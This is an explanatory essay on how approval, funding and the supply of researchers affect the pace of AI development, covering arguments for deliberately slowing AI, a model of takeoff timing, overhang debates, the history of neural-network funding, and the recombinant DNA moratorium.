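# How social norms, funding and the supply of researchers affect the pace of risky AI development

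## How approval, money and researchers determine the pace of AI

The pace of AI development is the speed at which the most capable AI systems improve. It differs from the speed at which companies sell AI or customers adopt it. For example, a company that moves chips from research to serving customers will sell more AI but improve its systems more slowly. The pace depends mostly on a few frontier labs, the companies that train systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some of their staff do capability research, which mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more. Others do safety research, which mainly aims to make the systems behave as intended and to detect or contain failures.

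Both kinds of work need compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems), researchers, money and permission to build. How much of these a project gets depends on approval, funding and the supply of skilled people, each of which affects the next. Disapproval changes who will work on a project, fund it or permit it. Money buys compute and pays staff. Skilled people use the money and compute to build better systems, by choosing which experiments to run and getting more out of the same chips.

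The first link is the weakest, because when one person or group refuses, another can still agree. A social norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, which people enforce by approval and disapproval rather than by law. A norm against some line of AI research takes effect when a graduate turns down a job, a pension fund excludes a company from its portfolio or a county votes against a data centre. Replaceability is how far the next available researcher or investor makes up for one who withdraws. If a lab loses an engineer and hires a runner-up who gets nine tenths as much done, it loses only a tenth of the first engineer's output. Displacement is the same problem on a larger scale, where work stops in one place and another organisation, country or funder takes it up. The effect of a withdrawal is therefore the difference between what happens and the counterfactual, which is what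 would have happened without it. Inputs can also substitute for one another, though people dispute how far. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking can replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields would suggest.

### Slowing AI on purpose

People who feared an AI catastrophe were for a long time reluctant to use approval, funding or the supply of researchers to slow AI deliberately. Grace (2022) complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that they would spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligent machine, then dismiss slowing the dangerous kind as too ambitious. The idea of not speeding AI up was popular among them, but actively slowing it down was close to taboo.

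Katja Grace, who wrote the essay for the research group AI Impacts, counted several things as slowing AI. General progress might slow, for example if funding for the whole field fell. People and money might move from the riskier work to other work. Or researchers might halt a category of work until they were highly confident it was safe, which for some systems could mean halting it permanently. She also listed ways to slow AI. People can decline to put their careers or money into AI progress, and can try to persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to do the same, or pay or shame them if persuasion fails. Researchers who think their own work might be lethal can organise. Governments can restrict the production and sale of chips, and labs can publish less so that their rivals learn less.

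As evidence that this happens, she lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Small obstacles can also delay a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

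The list shows that restraint is common, but not how much it delayed each technology. One entry also suggests that restraint can do harm. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. The most telling case is the genetic alteration and cloning of humans, which countries with quite different cultures have barely pursued, even though they had no explicit agreement and it might have given them an advantage over one another.

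People can coordinate without an agreement, as Grace shows with everyday examples. Nobody eats sand, because nobody who understands sand wants to. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among those who find them more attractive than modern ones, because it would be odd. Some norms about acceptable speech spread because people fear being punished for failing to punish others, so a norm can hold even where few people accept the reasons for it. If AI really were likely to kill its makers, good information would be enough to deter them, as it is with eating sand. Otherwise, coordination would have to rely on social pressure, which works more slowly.

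In May 2023, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller drew on those slower mechanisms to forecast that unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence would set off a moral backlash, which would act through four chokepoints. The first is talent. Scholars in fields that already carry a stigma, such as intelligence research, are used to hostility, whereas AI researchers have known mostly prestige and could move to well-paid work in cybersecurity or games. The second is funding, where Miller relied on the idea that disgust spreads by contact. A small AI lab could taint the large corporation that owns it, investors would sell, and the corporation would have to shed the lab or accept a lower share price. The third is suppliers, including chip sellers, banks and landlords. Law comes last because governments find it much easier to ban what the public already condemns, as they did with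 chemical weapons after the First World War.

Miller presented this as a prediction, though he told readers in discussion that he would probably go on to argue for a backlash as a strategy. He thought most AI researchers might leave such a strongly stigmatized field, but he did not estimate how many would leave or how long a lab would take to replace them, and the effect on pace depends on both. Readers also objected that sexual content did not get the internet banned, and that the outrage would most likely focus on misuse of today's narrower systems, while Miller is worried about more general ones.

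Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI: Foundations* (April 2023, according to the LessWrong forum's index of posts, *Slowing Down AI*) is more of a checklist. It starts from the idea that "slowing AI" covers many interventions with different side effects, so one should ask which labs each intervention slows, and when. Slowing the more careful labs, or only the leading ones, could leave a larger number of less careful labs close together at the front. Time gained late, when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems, should be worth more than time gained early.

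*The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes slowing AI as a far more popular position among people concerned with AI risk since Grace's essay. Even so, it did not seem to be a priority. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* describes hearing surprisingly little about it from effective altruists and safety researchers, the two groups that might have been most expected to take it up.

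### What delay buys and what it costs

The main argument for delay is that it gives useful things time to happen. Grace supposes that huge efforts might delay AI by only a couple of years. In those years, safety researchers would keep working, governments that could not cooperate before may become able to, and public opinion may shift as fast as it did in February 2020, when people realized that a pandemic was coming.

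Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models part of this mathematically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger builds up with each month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, and with each step to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

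That figure follows from the assumptions, because Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match another group's guess about how much a strict safety regime would cut the risk. The model's structure is more informative than the number. If safety research produces no useful knowledge, delay in this model only lengthens the exposure to dangerous systems, so there is no reason to slow down. The case for slowing down therefore depends on safety research continuing during the delay and succeeding. An intervention that cuts safety and capabilities research equally loses much of the benefit of delay.

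Waiting also has drawbacks. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people now alive may die before the cures arrive. Grace thinks narrower systems aimed at medicine could deliver a good part of the benefit anyway, but notes that others disagree. She also quotes Nick Beckstead's 2015 argument that advanced AI might help prevent other catastrophes, so getting it sooner would mean fewer years of exposure to them. Stein-Perlman also lists the misuse of existing AI and conflict between great powers, which would both have more time to happen.

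Another objection is that somebody less careful will build the dangerous system regardless. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose reasons Grace answers, asked whether pressure on AI labs would mean losing an arms race, since it would slow American labs, and the most careful of them first. Grace replies with some simple games in which two players each choose whether to build. In the first, a player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. This is an arms race, because building is always the better choice. She then adds a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. If that chance is 50 per cent, each player does best to copy the other, so mutual restraint becomes stable.

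Under Grace's payoffs, the game is still an arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent neither player should build even if the other does. Grace says she made the numbers up. But she reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, which in her game would still mean an arms race. The reply works for people who are much more pessimistic than that, or who count extinction as far worse than ten times the cost of building, as she thinks one should. It does establish that having a rival is no reason to go faster until somebody has said how dangerous the AI would be.

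### Half the research, much more than half the pace

Gan's model shows why pressure that leads a lab to halve the share of its compute used for capability research would not double the time to the next milestone.

In the model, the speed of progress is the product of two quantities. The first is research productivity, which depends on the current level of capability and rises as AI systems help with the work. The second is research capacity, which is the compute devoted to capability research raised to the power of 0.5. This exponent is an elasticity, which means that a 1 per cent increase in research compute raises speed by about 0.5 per cent, and quadrupling the compute only doubles the speed. The lab's total compute doubles every six months whatever share goes to research, so at a fixed share, research capacity doubles every twelve months.

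To get from the start of the takeoff period to its end, a lab must pile up a fixed quantity of research, the same at any speed. Write x for the share of compute spent on capability research and T(x) for the number of months the period then takes. Adding up research capacity month by month gives a total proportional to x^0.5 × (e^(gT(x)) − 1), where g is the growth rate of capacity, ln 2/12 per month. The total must be the same on a slower path as on a reference path with share x0 and length T0. Setting the two equal gives Gan's formula:

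e^(gT(x)) = 1 + (x0/x)^0.5 × (e^(gT0) − 1)

Gan sets the reference share at 50 per cent and the reference length at 18 months. Capacity doubles every twelve months, so over 18 months e^(gT0) is 2^1.5, or about 2.83, and the last bracket is 1.83. Halving the share to 25 per cent makes x0/x equal to 2, and its square root is 1.41. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59. Capacity takes 1.84 doublings, or 22.1 months, to grow by that factor. Halving the share therefore delays arrival by about four months.

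Strict proportion would have given 36 months. Diminishing returns (the square root) and growth in compute both shorten the period, and either alone would account for most of the reduction. The period would take about 25.5 months with only diminishing returns and about 23.4 months with only growth in compute. Growth in compute matters because a slower lab reaches each later stage with more chips than a faster lab had when it got there.

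| Share of compute on capability research | Length of takeoff period (months) | Change from the 50% case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.6 | −3.4 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 0 |
| 25% | 22.1 | +4.1 |
| 12.5% | 26.6 | +8.6 |
| 5% | 33.1 | +15.1 |
| 1% | 45.6 | +27.6 |

Halving the share again never adds more than six months, however small the share already is. By the same calculation, a lab that raises its share to 95 per cent gains less than four months.

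Nobody has measured any of these inputs. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the square root and the six-month doubling, and imposed the 50 per cent share. Gan describes the result as a scenario, and uses it mainly to compare labs that race one another with labs under a common rule that limits all of them at once. Only the shape of the relationship carries over to other cases.

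The formula describes a lab that diverts compute it already has, whereas investors who lose confidence slow the growth of compute, which Gan takes as given. If compute doubled every twelve months instead of every six, and the research share stayed at 50 per cent, the period would end at about 22.5 months by the same equations. Slower growth has little effect at first, because the lab starts with the same chips, but over a year and a half it causes about as much delay as halving the research share.

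### Does progress catch up after a pause?

The best-known technical objection to slowing AI, the "overhang", also rests on the growth of compute. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, illustrates it with an imaginary worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, labs can immediately train systems with far more compute than anyone could have used before it, and progress comes in a burst. *Cruxes for overhang* measures the overhang by how much more compute labs could put into training if they wanted to and were allowed to. If the objection is right, a pause gains little time and may leave the world worse off, because people would have less chance to study each new system before the next one arrived.

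Gan's equations can be used to estimate how much a halt would delay progress. Suppose a lab stops capability research completely for the first twelve months while its compute keeps doubling every six months, and then returns to a 50 per cent share. The takeoff period ends after about 23.2 months instead of 18, so a year's halt delays the end by a little over five months. Once research resumes, the takeoff takes 11.2 months instead of 18. The objection is right that progress would be faster after a halt and would make up most of the lost time, but wrong if it implies that progress would make up all of it. A participant in the discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, who believed strongly in overhang, also conceded that the path with a pause always ends up behind the path without one.

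*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that compute would not keep growing as before during a real pause. It adds that a halt would also mean less research, less investment in supporting infrastructure and fewer people entering the field, each of which is a bottleneck in its own right. A sharp jump would be more likely if the halt held back only one input while the others kept growing. In Gan's terms, if compute stopped growing along with the research, a twelve-month halt would delay arrival by the full twelve months and no burst would follow.

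So the two sides disagree about which activities a pause would stop. A ban on only very large training runs would let companies keep selling their existing AI and buying chips to run it, which would leave a large overhang. A general loss of money or approval would leave a small one, because it would hold back chips, staff and ideas together. *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that AI development would partly catch up after a pause, but leaves open how much.

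History offers limited evidence on overhang, in which a technology jumps back to its old trend after an interruption. Heninger looked for examples in other technologies and found no clear ones. Land speed records came closest, but the effect did not last, and few people ever put much effort into them. A reader suggested warships, because the Washington naval treaty limited battleship building between the world wars and the American carrier fleet then grew about eightfold from 1941 to 1945, counting a small carrier as about a third of a large one. Heninger looked into this and found that some naval tonnage data were wrong by a factor of ten. Another participant objected that the United States built the carriers because it was at war. Both points seem fair, so the carriers are weak evidence for overhang, but the lack of clear examples is also weak evidence against it, because people have rarely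 halted a strategic technology everywhere and then let work resume.

### What to ask of an attempt to change the pace

When researchers walk out, a funder pulls back or a government withholds money, the announcement gives the size of the action but little information about its effect. Estimating the effect starts with identifying who withheld or added what, because halving a research budget, halving a growth rate and halving a workforce are different interventions with different delays. The next step is to work out who could replace what was withheld, and how quickly. The replacement might come from a rival lab, another country, an investor with fewer scruples or new graduates. Only then can anyone estimate how much the pace changed compared with what would have happened otherwise, and the answer will often be a range because that counterfactual is itself a guess. The final step is to find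 out what ended or sustained the effect. A norm can outlive its advocates once it becomes law or professional habit, but if it depends on a few people's resolve, it may last only as long as they stay in their jobs.

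## Neural networks from 1969 to 2012: a field without approval or funding

Neural networks are the technology behind today's most capable AI systems. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and it learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. From the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers and their main funders regarded the approach as a dead end and preferred symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Neural networks returned to favour in the late 1980s, lost it again in the 1990s and regained it after an image-recognition contest in 2012. Because the field lost and regained both approval and funding twice, its history gives some idea of how much difference they made.

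### What the perceptron could not do

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights using examples. Rosenblatt showed that if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, training will find one in a finite number of steps.

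For some tasks, no such weights exist. A perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, can compute the logical function "and". If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are on. But no weights will give "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is on. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t. With both inputs off, the total is zero and the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative. Each input alone must produce a 1, so a and b are both greater than t. Because t is not negative, their sum is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

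An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem, because it can switch on only when both inputs are on and then cancel their effect on the output. But nobody in the 1960s had a reliable rule for training a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out the limits of the single-layer machine in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They proved, for example, that a perceptron cannot in general determine whether a figure is all in one piece if each of its fixed feature detectors covers only a small part of the image. They proved nothing comparable about networks that learn in several layers. Their "intuitive judgement" was that extending the perceptron to several layers would be "sterile", but they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

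### How a limited result became a general verdict

Few readers noticed the distinction. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved to find out why. The limits of single-layer machines were already known. A 1961 review had used "exclusive or" to illustrate them, and Rosenblatt had listed the difficulty of separating a figure from its background among his worst problems. The big change by 1969 was that hardly anyone was left to defend the approach.

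Besides Rosenblatt's group, the United States had two main neural-network projects, and both gave up neural networks years before Minsky and Papert published. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University tried and failed to train networks with several adjustable layers. In about 1965 it moved to adaptive antennas, where its learning rule for single layers worked very well. The second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, ran short of money and ideas at about the same time and switched to symbolic AI.

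Rosenblatt carried on but could not get enough money for the large machine he wanted to build. The Office of Naval Research could give $40,000 or $50,000, according to Marvin Denicoff, who worked there. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. By one estimate it supplied about 75 per cent of American AI funding from 1964 to 1974, and it had chosen symbolic AI. Denicoff recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out, because he offered science rather than applications. Because one agency controlled so much of the money, Rosenblatt had almost no other source of funding. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

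Concern about funding was also one of the critics' motives. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers were asking for funds to build bigger machines though they seemed to be getting nowhere. Papert later acknowledged "some hostility" behind the work, and said that part of the drive came from seeing funding and effort go to waste. In an essay on the episode (Papert, 1988), he also complained that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale.

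Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to the book in 1970, objecting that no perceptron enthusiast would regard the single-layer machine as typical and that early work on four-layer machines looked promising. But this work was only promising, while symbolic AI already had working programs, students and ARPA's support. By 1976, the symbolic AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon were citing the absence of competing theories as evidence for their own approach. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran concludes that the official version, in which the book had shown that neural networks must be abandoned, came from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution.

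Olazaran belongs to a school of sociology that refuses on principle to explain the end of a scientific dispute by one side's technical superiority. But his own interviews suggest that technical failure mattered more than this approach allows. Widrow, an enthusiast, said he "tried, and tried, and tried" to train layered networks before giving up. Technical failure better explains why researchers left in the mid-1960s, while the general verdict against neural networks better explains why so few replaced them in the following 15 years. Minsky and Papert's book may also have discouraged students by leaving nothing for a beginner to do. Minsky said in 1981 that they had solved all the easy problems.

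### Cuts to AI as a whole

The best-known cuts of the 1970s fell mainly on symbolic AI, the approach that had won out over neural networks. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a critical report by Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on fluid dynamics. Lighthill described it as a lay person's impression after two months of reading and talking to researchers. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help in deciding on requests for AI money. But the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, then the most important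 in the country.

Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but opposed funding an ambitious science of machine intelligence that would join the two. The council printed his report with replies from other scientists, including Michie. AI research continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *AI winter* (2021), a copy of an encyclopedia article. The same article exaggerates when it claims that the report led to the complete dismantling of AI research in England. It dates the large-scale revival to 1983, when the government started the £350 million Alvey programme in response to Japan's plan for a new generation of computers. Britain had held back for about a decade before fear of falling behind Japan led it to resume large-scale research.

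In the United States, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment in 1969, amid concern during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities. It restricted the Defense Department to basic research with "direct and apparent" military use. Technology's Stories' *AI Evolution* also attributes ARPA's cuts, which it says began in the early 1970s, to researchers' failure to produce the thinking machines they had promised. Under George Heilmeier, its director in the mid-1970s, DARPA applied a narrower test of military usefulness, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

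The cuts were smaller than their reputation suggests, however. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's money for the three leading university centres did not "diminish much", although the agency demanded more reports and quicker results. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. It also spent $3 million a year for five years on speech recognition, then declined to fund a second phase after a dispute over how to test the systems. IBM and other companies continued working on speech recognition with their own money.

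Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories may have suffered while the rest of the field grew.

He places the real AI winter in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In 1983 DARPA had announced a ten-year Strategic Computing Program worth $1 billion. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, show the boom but only the first hint of the bust:

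| Year | DARPA, basic AI research | DARPA, applied AI research | All federal AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 56 | 105.6 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 78 | 157.1 |
| 1986 | 41 | 138 | 252 |
| 1987 | 44 | 135.5 | 257 |
| 1988 | 36 | 151 | 274 |

DARPA cut its basic AI research by 18 per cent in 1988, but total federal spending was still rising. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, then fell from $35 million a year in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. By then the companies that sold specialised AI computers had collapsed, because ordinary workstations had caught up with their expensive machines, and military contractors had struggled to meet the programme's targets.

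### The revival of the 1980s

Neural networks recovered while enthusiasm for expert systems was fading, mainly because of back-propagation, a method for training several layers at once. It runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The method uses ordinary calculus, so it needs units whose output changes smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold.

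Paul Werbos described backpropagation in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis, but hardly anyone took it up. It became widely known only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published it with convincing demonstrations.

The field then grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988, by one count that Olazaran cites. A meeting in Utah in 1986 drew 160 people, and one in San Diego the next year drew 1,500. Many of the newcomers were engineers and physicists, so the field did not have to wait for a new generation of students. Widrow went to the Utah meeting after two decades away, and nobody recognised him until a speaker mentioned his work from 1963 and he raised his hand to introduce himself.

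Funders followed more cautiously. A study for DARPA proposed spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years, but the agency approved $33 million over 28 months. That was about $14 million a year, compared with the $187 million DARPA spent on AI in 1988. European governments and Japanese companies started programmes too. The networks soon read handwritten postcodes and played good backgammon, but they remained small. During the 1990s, other statistical methods with firmer mathematical foundations often did as well or better, and neural networks went out of fashion again.

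### The Canadian programme and the 2012 result

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds small international groups to work on long-term questions, started a programme on neural computation under Hinton, by then at the University of Toronto. Its members included Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. The budget was small, reportedly a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and paid mostly for researchers to meet and exchange ideas. Universities and other funders paid their salaries and supported their students.

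In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to identify the objects in photographs. They had trained a network on about 1.2 million labelled images for roughly six days, using two graphics chips made for video games. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best competing entry. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

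CIFAR helped to keep a small community together when few other funders were interested, and Geoffrey Hinton, who led its programme, ran the team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Without CIFAR, somebody would probably still have produced a comparable result within a year or two. Hinton had a university post and had worked on neural networks through worse times. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland, who were not in the programme, had already won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011 with a similar network trained on graphics chips.

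### How much time did the field lose?

Back-propagation is the main evidence for a long delay. The method was available in 1974 and needed only mathematics that researchers already knew, yet it took 12 years to catch on. A larger field would probably have noticed it sooner. Researchers adopted it very quickly once approval returned, which suggests that the shortage of people had held it back.

The opposing view is that more funding would have achieved little with the computers of the time. War on the Rocks names computing power as the key limit on AI progress before the 1980s. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless on 1960s hardware, even if Rosenblatt had found the money. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that in later decades engineers could have built special circuits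 for neural networks, but that these would have used far more silicon than ordinary processors, at a time when silicon was very expensive.

The revival is the best evidence that this second view is mostly right. From 1986 the field had the training method, hundreds of new researchers and government money, yet the big result in image recognition took another 26 years. The 2012 network used back-propagation and a layered design that LeCun had developed in the 1980s. It also used some newer techniques, but the largest differences were the graphics chips and the number of labelled images. The chips had improved because people wanted better video games.

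More funding could have saved some of that time. If the cost of a given computation halves roughly every two years, training the 2012 network would have cost about 32 times as much in 2002 and about 8,000 times as much in 1986. The training took a week on two graphics chips, so a well-funded laboratory could have afforded it in 2002. The data would have been harder to get earlier, because the photographs came from the internet and researchers had only recently found a cheap way to get people to label them online.

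The verdict of 1969 therefore probably delayed the training method by up to a decade, but did little to delay the breakthrough of 2012. The second loss of favour, in the 1990s and 2000s, may have delayed it more, because by then chips were cheap enough for extra funding and researchers to make a difference. Together, the two plausibly delayed the 2012 result by a few years, and by ten at most. The rapid change after 2012 also resembles an overhang, since chips had kept improving while few people worked on the networks that would use them.

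Safety played no part in this restraint. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* points out that AI research nearly ended by the early 1970s for reasons other than fear of a robot takeover. Minsky and Papert wanted money to go to methods they thought would work, Lighthill doubted that the field was worth its cost, and Congress wanted the military to stop paying for research it did not need. Restraint of this kind ends as soon as somebody shows that the technology works. Under a norm against dangerous AI, by contrast, success would strengthen the reasons for restraint but also make the technology more tempting to build.

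## Biologists who halted their own research: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Neural networks lost support after 1969 because experts doubted that they would work. In 1974, by contrast, a group of American molecular biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments because the technique worked and nobody could predict how the resulting organisms would behave outside a laboratory. Fifty years later, another group of scientists warned against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Both groups included people who had wanted to do the work, and neither could rely on a law to prevent it.

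### The letter of July 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In 1972 researchers in California found that a certain enzyme leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. They could then add a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and let bacteria copy it. Scientists usually chose *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut.

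In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to warn that the result might end up in gut bacteria. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the work, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules for recombinant DNA.

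By the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work at a conference, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who met with six colleagues for a day in April 1974.

In the letter that followed, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. They asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plan to put other animal DNA into bacteria. They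 also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that the risk was potential, not demonstrated, and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

The request was fairly easy to accept because it left most of the field free to carry on, and the planned meeting meant that people could expect a decision within months. The eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had developed the method and had a great deal to lose by waiting. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama responded with a 16-page memorandum promising to stop experiments he had already begun. Others resented the request, including the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson. He called the statement pompous, partly because a word missing from the version printed in *Nature* made it seem to ban his long-standing research.

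The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. Berg and Singer (1995), who had helped to organise it, say the same in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim means only that no breach came to light. Scientists did have a good reason to comply, since they earned credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publishing would have exposed a breach.

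### Asilomar and the end of the pause

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed sharply. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the strict rules that one working group had proposed. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard.

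On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for accidents, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor could gain authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to agree on their own rules. The next morning a large majority supported Brenner's motion: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected to approving something without seeing the wording.

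*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching precautions to each experiment's estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the most dangerous permitted work needed airlocks and showers. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

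The conference also encouraged researchers to use bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside the laboratory, a new kind of safety measure. One group stayed up late to design a safer virus for carrying genes into bacteria. The later NIH rules required some experiments to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive in the environment. The usual argument for delay is that safety research can catch up, and here it did so quickly. Biologists knew how to work on the problem, and solving it was the quickest way to resume their own research.

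### Grant conditions and who escaped them

The day after the Asilomar conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines, which were stricter than those agreed at Asilomar. NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines would govern its own laboratories and those of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. It planned to send the guidelines to all of these grantees and contractors, and to ask journals to have authors describe their precautions. Because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, scientists who ignored the rules risked losing their funding.

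Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for the research they funded. But companies and foreign laboratories without American grants had no obligation to follow them, as the US government acknowledged in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*. Most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). The prospect of compulsory rules gave them a reason to. Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977, and one proposal would have stopped all the research pending a risk assessment. None of the bills passed, although several states and towns made their own rules. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months from July 1976, about as long as the scientists' own moratorium.

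The general pause therefore lasted just over seven months, but restrictions lasted much longer:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg's group asks scientists to defer two types of experiment |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar conference ends the general pause but keeps some experiments off limits |
| June 1976 | NIH issues binding guidelines for the research it funds |
| December 1978 | NIH relaxes the guidelines and adds a procedure for revising them |
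| January 1980 | NIH eases precautions for some work with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts research with K-12 and a few similar organisms |
| April 1982 | NIH revises the rules again but keeps them mandatory for institutions it funds |

NIH relaxed the rules because evidence accumulated that the early fears were exaggerated. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. Researchers also learned that species exchange genes in nature, so the experiments were less novel than they had seemed. After 20 years and millions of experiments, Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health. In 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the letter, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH's committee voted 17 to 3 in favor of keeping them mandatory.

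The effect on pace was probably modest. The moratorium delayed the experiments it named by about seven months, and the later rules made some work slower and more expensive for several years. In 1978, for example, a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert travelled to a high-security laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene. The rules were binding, but Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the strictest precautions by building the gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue. It produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978.

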